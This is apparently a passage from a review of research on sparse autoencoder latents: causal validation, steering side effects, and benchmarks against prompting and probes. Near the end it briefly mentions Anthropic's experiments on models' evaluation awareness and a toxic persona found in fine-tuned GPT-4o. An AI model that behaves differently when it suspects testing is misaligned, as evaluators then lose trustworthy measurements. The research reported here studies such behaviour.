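Similarity between directions is another association that can mislead. When researchers know a feature's direction, they often say that a dictionary has recovered the feature if at least one decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the known direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a single-author toy study, tests whether the matched latents also respond to their features.

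Bal used a toy network based on Elhage's. It compresses 32 artificial features into 8 numbers, with each feature absent from 95% of inputs, and after training it keeps 22 features. Bal trained two TopK dictionaries of 128 latents on the network's activations, a good one with 4 active latents per input and a deliberately poor one with 13. For each feature, he found the latent with the most similar decoder direction and presented inputs containing only that feature. He counted the latent as causally inert if it never fired on those inputs, because ablating it then changes nothing.

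In the repeatable version of the audit, all 22 features had a match in the good dictionary, and 2 of those matches were inert. The poor dictionary had 18 matches, and 3 were inert. On another operating system, one borderline feature makes that 4 of 19. The 77% in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier run of the poor dictionary. It covers all 22 latents paired with a feature, 17 of which were inert, and Bal names only one of those 17 as having passed the 0.9 threshold.

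The inert matches in the good dictionary had similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have removed them. They arose because the toy network stores some features in almost exactly opposite directions, as often happens under superposition. Features 1 and 8 are such a pair, and the dictionary had only one latent along the line they share. That latent fires whenever feature 1 is present but never for feature 8, because its code can't be negative. Feature 8 counted as matched to this latent only because Bal ignored the sign of the similarity, which he describes as the usual practice.

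A researcher who took the sign into account would conclude that the dictionary has no latent for feature 8. The latent is still useful for steering, however, so the word "inert" overstates the failure. When Bal set it to a negative value, the network's output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. The same was true of all five inert matches in the main run, with ratios from 143 to 310. Someone who tested these latents only by ablation would wrongly conclude that their directions had no effect on the features.

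Bal also ran a small check on a published GPT-2 dictionary with 83 hand-written concepts. The true directions are unknown, so he used the difference in means between eight prompts with each concept and eight without it, and lowered the matching threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched latents never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether that latent has several meanings or whether the difference-in-means directions share a component unrelated to the topics. In the toy network, he could find every inert match before any intervention by running the encoder once on inputs that contain the feature and counting how often the latent fired.

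## Side effects of intervening on one latent

An attribution estimates how an edit affects one output the researcher chose. The same edit can change that output as planned and also change many other outputs. A clean intervention makes the intended change and leaves everything else alone. A stronger edit is more likely to make the intended change but also more likely to disturb something else, so a researcher has to measure both.

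### Moving Paris to Asia

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separately scores whether an intervention changes the target attribute and whether it leaves other attributes unchanged. The benchmark covers five kinds of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, and tests a model on several attributes of each. For a city, these are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. An intervention on a supposed continent feature should change the model's answer about a city's continent but not its answers about the other attributes.

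1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", but give the feature the value recorded for Tokyo. The model should answer "Asia".
3. Make the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

The cause score is the share of swaps that produce the new answer when the question is about the target attribute. The isolation score is the share that keep the old answer when the question is about another attribute. RAVEL ranks methods by the average of the two. An edit that does nothing still averages 50% on questions the model answers correctly, because it scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolation.

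The table shows some of the average scores for Llama 2 7B at each method's best layer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by training on swaps that should change the answer. The multi-task version also trains on swaps that should leave it unchanged.

| Method | New entities | New prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
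| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage. It was trained without any swaps, and a classifier then picked the latents for each attribute. It was also an early design with an $L_1$ penalty. The edits replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, so some of the disturbance may have come from leaving out the reconstruction error.

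Some side effects seem to come from the model itself. All five methods that trained on labels or swaps had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, though they could separate language from continent. This may not be a fault. If Paris were in Japan, its people might well speak Japanese, so a model that changes both the country and the language could be drawing a sensible conclusion. The isolation score still counts the changed language as an error.

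Later benchmarks kept both scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapted RAVEL to newer dictionaries by training a mask that selects which latents to copy from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris. Of the seven SAE designs compared, Matryoshka SAEs scored best, although they did slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction. Another *SAEBench* test, which doesn't use swaps, ablates the leading latents for one class of text, usually 20, and checks whether a probe for that class gets worse while the probes for other classes do not. *MIB* (2025) repeated the city test on Gemma 2 2B. DAS did best, and all five methods scored lowest on country.

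Improving a dictionary in other ways doesn't necessarily make its edits cleaner. *C2R* (2026) reduced feature splitting and absorption, but its RAVEL scores were about the same as those of the unmodified dictionaries. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a cause score of 0.6, roughly double that of other SAEs at similar sparsity. Success at causal editing may also depend heavily on the search for the right latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* cites Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that SAEs with frozen random encoders and decoders were about as good at causal editing as fully trained ones.

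### Forecasting how messy an edit will be

RAVEL needs a known target and many swaps for every feature, so someone choosing among 100,000 latents would want a less demanding way to predict side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether statistics available before any steering can predict them.

Duan sampled 300 latents from a published dictionary for each of four models, excluding latents that almost never or almost always fire. The dictionaries for GPT-2 and Pythia 70M use ReLU, the one for Gemma 2 2B uses JumpReLU, and the one for Llama 3.1 8B uses TopK.

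1. Collect passages of 48 tokens, including some on which the latent fires strongly, some random ones, and some on which it fires weakly or not at all.
2. Add the latent's decoder direction to the activation at the last token, at strength 1.
3. Record $\Delta\ell_i$, the change on passage $i$ in the logits (the scores for all possible next tokens), and $\Delta u_i$, the change in the latents of a second dictionary one to four layers later.

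Stability measures whether the edit pushes the output the same way on every passage. If $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\left(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)$$

Absolute stability ignores the sign of each cosine, so it stays high even when an edit pushes in opposite directions along the same line on different passages. The table gives an example with three passages and a two-token vocabulary.

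| Changes in the two logits on three passages | Signed stability | Absolute stability |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 0.33 | 1 |
| (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Collateral spread counts how many later latents move by more than 0.05, and divides by the size of the change in the logits so that strong edits don't look worse just for being strong:

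$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\#\{j : |\Delta u_{ij}| > 0.05\},\qquad \tilde C = \frac{C}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert\Delta\ell_i\rVert}$$

The count covers a fixed panel of later latents that fire often. In GPT-2, adding one direction typically moved 12 to 15 of them.

Unlike RAVEL's scores, these measures don't assess whether an edit achieves its purpose. An edit can be perfectly stable and still promote the wrong words. The collateral count also includes latents that ought to move. If raising a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also raises a later latent for San Francisco, the count goes up, even though most researchers would call that part of the intended effect.

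The statistics that might forecast these two measures fall into four groups:

- decoder geometry, which covers the lengths of the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, the angle between them, and how crowded the decoder direction's neighbourhood is
- activation statistics, such as the firing rate and the average and maximum activation
- co-activation, meaning how many other latents tend to fire at the same time, and how evenly
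- the direct effect on the logits, meaning how large the decoder direction's token scores are under the logit lens and whether a few tokens dominate them

The geometry of decoder directions could help predict how many later latents an intervention changes as a side effect. By the first-order estimate that attribution also uses, this is roughly the number of later latents whose gradients overlap enough with the decoder direction of the latent being changed. A decoder direction in a crowded region probably overlaps with more of these gradients.

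Duan fitted a linear regression to four fifths of the latents, predicted the values for the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every latent had a prediction. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values. "Full set" means all the statistics except those that measure the size of the latent's activations.

| Model | Signed stability, from firing rate | Signed stability, from full set | Later latents moved, from firing rate | Later latents moved, from full set |
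|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.09 | 0.59 | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.02 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

The forecasts are clearly better than chance and better than firing rate. But their rank correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, so they sort latents roughly and are a weak guide to any one of them.

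Part of the signal for Llama arises because the decoder directions in its dictionary have different lengths, so adding them all at strength 1 changes the activation more for some latents than for others. Decoder length had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the effect on the logits, and a larger change to the activation naturally affects more later latents. After Duan removed the influence of effect size and typical activation from the stability scores, the forecasts of signed stability still had a correlation with the remainder of 0.56 for GPT-2, 0.49 for Pythia and 0.37 for Llama. For Gemma, the correlation fell to 0.24, and no set of statistics predicted its absolute stability well even before this adjustment.

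The most predictive single statistic also differs between models. In GPT-2, crowding best predicted the number of later latents moved, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, the size of the direct effect on the logits best predicted that number, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma, the strongest correlation was between the length of the encoder vector and signed stability, at 0.35.

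In Pythia, latents in more crowded regions had less stable effects (correlation −0.36). Lim and colleagues had found that crowded latents in Pythia 70M were the most likely to recur in a retrained dictionary. The latents most likely to recur may therefore also have less stable effects when intervened on, although the two studies used different dictionaries.

### Choosing latents by forecast

Duan then used the forecasts to choose which latents to steer. Duan fitted a regression to some of the 300 latents and used it to rank the others by a combined score, which is higher when effects are stable and lower when they spread to collateral targets. Among latents with similar predicted effect sizes, Duan took the 25 to 32 with the best forecasts and the same number with the worst, and steered both groups on new passages. The table shows the main comparison for each model, using geometry alone for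 GPT-2 and the full set of predictors for the others.

| Model | Absolute stability, best group | Absolute stability, worst group | Collateral per unit of effect, best group | Collateral per unit of effect, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

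Only GPT-2 improved significantly on both measures, and its gain in collateral spread was not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple comparisons. Pythia improved only in stability, and Llama only in collateral spread, by about a quarter. Gemma's collateral spread fell by 4%, but its best group also had slightly larger effects on the logits, which by itself lowers the ratio. Even the latents with the best forecasts were only relatively clean. In Gemma and Llama their average cosine was about 0.2, so they pushed the output in quite different directions on different passages.

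The study supports using easily computed statistics to shorten a list of latents within a model and dictionary where someone has already steered a few hundred of them. The regression is fitted to those steering measurements, and the results give no evidence that one fitted to GPT-2 would work on Gemma. Even within the same model, a wider dictionary weakened the result. With 128,000 latents for Llama instead of 32,000, the forecasts still did much better than firing rate, but the best group was no longer significantly better than the worst on either measure.

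Intervention strength also limits the forecasts. Duan's main experiments used a strength of 1 at a single token, far below the strengths at which Soo and colleagues saw a Gemma model's predictions begin to worsen. In GPT-2, the only model in which Duan varied the strength, the advantage in collateral spread disappeared at a strength of 2. The forecasts therefore can't be relied on to predict the effects of clamping a latent to ten times its maximum.

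### The same ablation, different words

Duan's stability scores for Gemma were low, but they don't show how a latent's effects differ from one another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* examines this in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer Duan also steered, using three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each. For each latent, it takes up to 64 prompts on which the latent fires and runs the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent. The latent's effect on a prompt is the difference in the logits between the two runs.

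The analysis scales every effect to length 1 and computes the average cosine over all pairs of the $n$ prompts:

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

Effects count as sharing one direction if their score is at least 0.8. This threshold is demanding, since the score would be 0.5 if each effect were the sum of a common part and an equally long part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another.

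For latents that don't meet the stricter criterion, the analysis tests for looser patterns. Their effects may lie along one line but point in opposite directions, form several groups that each share a direction, fill a subspace of up to eight dimensions, or vary in a few dimensions around a common average. The remaining latents either have effects spread over many dimensions or fit none of the patterns.

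The researchers applied this to two kinds of latent. The first kind is active in tasks that require the model to follow the prompt, such as repeating a random word that came after a certain sequence earlier in the prompt, or applying a rule about made-up words. They selected latents that fired on at least 90% of the examples in such a task. The second kind carries facts, and they found these latents with the RAVEL mask for a city's country. The table leaves out 8,750 latents of the second kind that had fewer than eight usable prompts.

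| Pattern of effects | Prompt-following tasks, all dictionaries | City's country, ReLU | City's country, TopK | City's country, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 3 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One line, both ways | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several directions | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| A few dimensions | 3 | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| No pattern fits | 159 | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
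| Total | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

Only 28 of the 10,871 cases had effects in a single direction.

The latents from the prompt-following tasks matter to the model's performance. In one task, the prompt pairs sets of trigger words with labels, and the model has to give the right label when the triggers appear again. Ablating nine TopK latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Together, the nine latents help raise the score of whichever word the prompt calls for, so ablating them lowers the score for "apple" on one prompt and for "car" on another. These effects largely cancel when averaged over many prompts, and no fixed list of words describes what the latents do.

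A constant steering vector can raise the probability of "apple" everywhere, but it seems unlikely to make a model copy better when the word to copy changes with every prompt. The researchers suggest that interventions on operations like copying may have to adapt to the prompt.

Latents for a city's country are more orderly, and about a third of those in the TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries had effects within a few dimensions. In the paper's example, removing a latent for France might raise the scores of other countries, such as Japan, or shift the model towards another language, such as Spanish, depending on how the prompt continues. Steering along a single direction is therefore likely to change the scores of related words too.

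Several choices in the design may make single directions look rarer than they are. The RAVEL mask picked 12,900 latents, a fifth of the ReLU dictionary, for one attribute. Many of them probably matter little, and any effect larger than numerical zero counted, so some of the diffuse patterns could come from negligible effects. Layer 12 is also a middle layer, and Arad and colleagues found that the latents that directly promote particular words are mostly in the last third of the layers. Finally, the analysis measures effects only on the logits. The edit is always along the decoder direction, so its effect may still be uniform a layer or two later and spread out only near the output.

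### Losses in general ability

It is hard to judge from changes in logits and later latents how much an edit harms the model, so researchers usually check whether the steered model still does well on tests unrelated to the edit.

Some of the measured losses are large. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma 3 12B with each of the three latents that ranked highest on a set of reasoning problems, and tested the steered model on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME (a school mathematics competition).

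| Latent | GPQA, unsteered | GPQA, steered | AIME, unsteered | AIME, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1053 | 37.9% | 13.6% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| 0 | 37.9% | 20.2% | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| 578 | 37.9% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The same intervention did very different amounts of damage depending on the latent, although the latents had no obvious differences. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form on many questions. The AIME percentages fit a test of only 30 problems, on which steering the middle latent would have reduced the number of correct answers from eight to three. The experiment used a single steering strength, and the paper calls it small-scale.

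Edits that achieve their aim can also make a model worse at other tasks. Duan cites O'Brien and colleagues (2024), who used an SAE to steer a model's refusals and made it safer but worse at unrelated tasks. *AbsTopK* (2025) found the same trade-off in Qwen and Gemma models. Ordinary SAE steering raised their scores on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, but lowered their scores on MMLU. The paper's own SAE design still made large gains on HarmBench and lost less on MMLU.

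*YaPO* (2026) learns a sparse steering vector by training, instead of picking a latent from a ranking, and uses it to adapt a model to different cultures. In every language tested, MMLU scores stayed close to those of the unsteered model, both for *YaPO* and for the methods it was compared with. Steering therefore doesn't have to reduce general ability, but MMLU is a lenient test because its answers are one token long. Cho and colleagues found more side effects on tasks with long answers, where the steering acts again at every token.

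An average can also stay steady when some answers improve and others get worse. Cho and colleagues counted the answers that steering Gemma 2 2B changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and calculated the share of these changes that went from right to wrong.

| Method and test | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net gain | Share for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, MMLU | 182 | 697 | 515 | 21% |
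| Fine-tuning, MMLU | 1,108 | 1,616 | 508 | 41% |
| Steering, MMLU-Pro | 40 | 51 | 11 | 44% |

Steering and fine-tuning improved the MMLU score by nearly the same amount, but fine-tuning made six times as many previously correct answers wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, steering changed 91 answers, but accuracy barely moved because the net gain was only 11 correct answers.

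## How interventions on latents compare with simpler methods

Cho and colleagues both steered Gemma 2 2B with latents and fine-tuned it, and found that steering turned far fewer of its correct MMLU answers into wrong ones. Many steering experiments don't test a simpler method on the same task, which makes it hard to tell what a dictionary of thousands or millions of latents adds. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent made Claude talk about the bridge, but an instruction to mention the bridge in every answer would probably have done that too, without any extra training.

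The obvious baselines are prompting, fine-tuning, and a vector computed from labelled examples, such as a difference in means. Each requires someone to name the target property first, and much of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders is about whether that requirement matters.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers in *AxBench*. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with two layers in each and 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from the automatic descriptions of latents in published dictionaries, so every concept had its own latent, at least according to those descriptions.

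The methods that learn from examples received 144 per concept, which cost less than a cent in total. Half were answers that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept, and half were Gemma's ordinary answers. The steering test had three steps.

1. Steer the model while it answers ten everyday instructions, and repeat this at 14 strengths.
2. Have a judge model rate every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and take the harmonic mean of the three ratings.
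3. Pick the best strength for that concept on five of the instructions and report the score on the other five.

The harmonic mean of 2, 2 and 1 is $3/(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1) = 1.5$. It is 0 whenever any rating is 0, so an answer that discusses the bridge but ignores the question scores 0.

Wu and colleagues also tested detection, which is how well each method separates passages that contain the concept from passages that don't. Some of the passages without the concept used a related word in a different sense. The table shows averages over the four layers.

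| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a trained edit to activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning of a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
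| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting did best on average. On the 2B model it scored about 0.7, about the same as LoReFT, but on the 9B model it reached almost 1.1 while LoReFT stayed below 0.8. Latents trailed the difference in means by much less than they trailed prompting. The difference in means beat the latent on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, while prompting beat it on 94%.

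The probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst steering vectors. This is expected from Haufe's distinction between filters and patterns, since a probe's weights are a filter and the difference in means is closer to a pattern. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both detection and steering. It uses the direction to measure the concept's strength in each activation, adds the direction in proportion to the strongest measurements, and adjusts it until the model is good at predicting answers that express the concept. Trained this way, it was the only steering vector in the test that came close to fine-tuning.

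Poor descriptions explain most of the SAE's failure at detection. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the latent, the SAE's AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Its steering score did not improve, so choosing a latent that fires on the concept was not enough to find one that produces it. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted how often each word appeared in a passage reached 0.914.

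Two aspects of the design probably hurt the SAEs' performance. Automatic descriptions tend to name particular words rather than broader ideas, and for the 2B model, the SAEs were trained on the base version but used to steer the chat version.

### A reply with better labels

In their May 2026 reply, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions of latents with tags from Stack Exchange posts. They used eleven of the site's forums, kept only tags with at least 50 posts, and then kept at most the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag from each forum. They tuned these settings on one layer of Gemma 2 9B and seven forums, then checked whether the method carried over to the other layer and the remaining four forums. Their dictionaries had only about ten active latents per token, fewer than AxBench's, and came from layers 17 and 32 instead of 20 and 31. A separate test with denser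 dictionaries gave similar results, so the extra sparsity probably made little difference.

With these labels, latents from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which had scored roughly 0.6 on the 9B model. Randomly chosen latents with their original descriptions scored about as poorly as AxBench had found. Prompting still scored higher than all of these methods.

But on the concept rating alone, latents nearly matched prompts, so most of their shortfall was in the rest of the answer. With a latent tagged "China" turned up, the model was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and gave a guide to Beijing, which scored 2 for concept and 0 overall. A latent tagged "alcohol" did better, scoring 1.5. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "an exercise in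 controlled damage" and do not recommend it for products.

The LoRA score is not directly comparable, because it comes from AxBench, with AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain LoRA on the tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the old descriptions, which suggests that "baseball" is an easier request than a machine-written description of a latent, and LoRA would probably have scored higher on them too. AxBench also sampled concepts at random from a list, while the reply scored the pairs that had matched best. LoRA can be trained for any tag on the site, but a dictionary only helps with the tags for which it has a good latent.

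Their pipeline also uses labels, so the natural baseline is a difference in means computed from the same tagged posts, but they did not include it. They suggest that AxBench got worse results partly because it used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept. They also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with their method.

The reply does show that well-chosen latents can steer much better than the AxBench average. Arad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they kept only latents with a strong effect on the output. A researcher who can choose from a whole dictionary is better placed than one who has to use the latent matched by an automatic description. Neither result shows latents steering better than a prompt.

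### Reading a property instead of changing it

If latents are the model's own concepts, a classifier built on them should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they ranked latents by difference in means and fitted a probe to the top 16 or 128.

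Kantamneni and colleagues compared the probes by simulating a practitioner who tries five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and uses whichever does best on validation data. The researchers then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether the test score rose. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner switched to an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because a method that does best on validation data by luck tends to do worse on test data.

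Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes under harder conditions, which were expected to favour latents. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. The SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any setting. The probes also did worse on average than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

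One of those eight tasks, detecting whether a sentence mentions a living room, shows why. The training sentences were in English and the test sentences in French. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it fires on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. Templeton and colleagues had found latents that respond to the same concept in several languages, but this wasn't one of them, and its English results gave no sign that it would fail in French.

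An earlier comparison by Anthropic researchers had slightly favoured SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline can produce that result. When SAE probes used only the last token of each text, they beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. When they used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%. But a standard probe can also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to attend to, and when it did, the SAE probes won on 8.7%.

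Kantamneni and colleagues present their results as one data point and "not a wholesale critique". They point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve probes only a little, because a linear probe with enough examples can find the same directions. Probing also tests detection, and a latent that is a mediocre detector could still be useful for an edit, although AxBench found that latents did worse than the difference in means at both detection and editing.

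### Whether a higher-scoring dictionary is a more useful one

New SAE designs usually come with evidence that they beat older SAEs, and Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare them on the same measures. It scores more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs on eight measures. Better reconstruction at the same sparsity, the usual sign of progress, did not reliably bring better scores on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight despite their weaker reconstruction. The scores can be used to rank dictionaries but not to decide whether one is worth using, since simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. Karvonen and colleagues kept those tasks to cover a wide range of uses.

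Some of the measures are unsound. Chanin (2026) audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using two. One is the class test, which ablates the leading latents for one class of text. The other takes a classifier that has learned a false cue, such as gender when all the doctors in its training data were men, and measures how much ablating the gender latents corrects it.

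Chanin scored dictionaries saved at many points during training. When the tests ablated 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, so by these scores a barely trained dictionary would be the best. He also trained dictionaries on artificial activations with known features. The false-cue score fell as these dictionaries recovered the true features better, at least when the test ablated many latents.

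Random variation was also a problem. One dictionary, scored five times on the class test with different random seeds and 50 latents ablated, averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two dictionaries scored once each would have to differ by 0.083, nearly the whole score, to be distinguished. To see whether the measures could guide small design choices, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants, and four of those seven were plain reconstruction measures. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

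The most dependable measure of concept quality was the probing test on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. The averaged RAVEL score was also stable. The Matryoshka design's lead in SAEBench is therefore still partly supported, because it ranked first on RAVEL and probing as well as on the two discredited measures.

Dictionaries with higher interpretability scores may not steer better either. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 dictionaries, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each one, they measured how well a language model could use descriptions of the latents to predict when they fire, then scored 100 of its latents on the AxBench steering test.

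Across all pairs of dictionaries, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. The more interpretable dictionary in a pair was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among dictionaries with about 50 active latents per token, and was indistinguishable from zero among those with 520 or more.

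Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that, when amplified, most changed how confident the model was in its next token. Average steering scores rose from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the model, and the correlation with interpretability dropped to 0.08, which is compatible with no relationship. The new scores are somewhat inflated because the final choice of latents for each dictionary used the steering score itself. The abstract's 52.52% improvement over Arad and colleagues' output score is easy to misread, because it is the difference between two percentage gains over unselected latents. Compared directly, the average steering scores are 41%, 37% and 13% higher on the three models.

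So a clear description is weak evidence that a latent will steer well, and hardly any evidence among latents already picked for their effect on the output. We would expect this from Arad and colleagues' finding that few latents score well on both input and output.

### Agents searching a dictionary

The same gap appears when AI agents choose the latent. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, built on models such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Each agent was given a concept and one layer of Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 latents. The 20 concepts included text in Portuguese, tax filings and descriptions of symptoms. An agent could write test texts, up to 64 at a time, and see which latents fired on them. It then had to submit one latent, which Tan and colleagues compared with one chosen by human experts.

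| Score | Best agent | Expert's latent |
|---|---|---|
| How highly the latent ranks on texts with the concept | 75.35 | 100 |
| How well it separates those texts from similar ones | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| How much steering with it adds the concept to the output | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Average of the three | 65.82 | 85.56 |

The top scores come from different agents, and each score is the mean of three runs. The steering score measures only the increase over both an unsteered model and a model steered in a random direction, so even the experts' latents are far from perfect.

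The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a latent that recognises the concept, but about half as good at finding one that produces it. Tan and colleagues read this as a weakness in the agents' ability to find causally effective latents. The agents' tools must explain some of the gap, since an agent could record activations but not steer. It had to predict the effect of an intervention from observational data, an inference that Guo and colleagues showed to be unreliable. Some of the experts' latents also came from a public list of latents that people already use for steering.

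### Known concepts and unknown ones

By the end of 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Nanda also co-wrote the probing study, which explains the reasoning behind this kind of decision. Kantamneni and colleagues argue there that if SAEs improve our understanding of models, they should beat good baselines on some practical task that is hard to fake. They found only a few cases where this had happened. In one, ablating latents was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for search patterns, when labelled examples were scarce. They also list failures, such as an attempt to remove knowledge about biological weapons, where simpler methods worked better.

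Defenders answer that these tasks all start from a concept somebody has already named. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised methods require knowing the concepts beforehand, and they describe the two approaches as complementary. Researchers found GPT-4o's toxic persona by comparing latents before and after fine-tuning. Nobody could have computed a difference in means for it before suspecting that it existed.

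The dictionary's contribution depends on whether another method would have found the same thing. Mentions of a "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of the reasoning model o3-mini, so someone reading the transcripts might have found the persona without the dictionary. The probing study contains two more cases, which could support arguments for or against the dictionary's usefulness.

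A latent that fires on ungrammatical text often did not match the labels in a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the mismatched sentences turned out to be ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the dataset's labels. In another dataset, the latent that best separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing fired mostly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop and the human texts often ended with a space, so a probe could score well without learning anything about style.

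Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that an ordinary logistic regression probe would have exposed both problems. It flags many of the same mislabelled sentences, and when run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responds mainly to punctuation. But they checked for these problems because they had already found them using latents. They grant latents one advantage in principle. A probe yields a single direction, while an SAE splits the same signal into several parts that a person can examine separately.

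The evidence against SAEs is therefore strong, but only for concepts that someone can name and illustrate with a hundred or so examples. For these concepts, a prompt is the first thing to try for changing the output, and a difference in means or a trained direction is the first thing to try inside the model. AxBench and the probing study cover only a few open models, mostly from the Gemma 2 family, but together they test hundreds of concepts and more than a hundred datasets. Jørgensen and Hansen's reply shows that choosing latents well narrows the gap but does not reverse it.

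However, prompting is not always an option. A model instructed to ignore any sign of being tested could infer from the instruction that it might be in a test, so Anthropic had to change the activations in its experiments on evaluation awareness. This is a reason to have a vector to add or subtract, but the difference in mean activations between test prompts and ordinary ones could supply that vector as well as a latent.

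The evidence that latents help researchers make discoveries is weaker. It consists of cases in which a latent led somebody to something surprising, and these successes do not show how often a search through a dictionary finds nothing, or finds a convincing latent that means little. The agent benchmark does not test discovery, because its agents receive the concept at the start. A better test would hide an unusual behaviour in a model and compare how often researchers find it with a dictionary and how often they find it by talking to the model.
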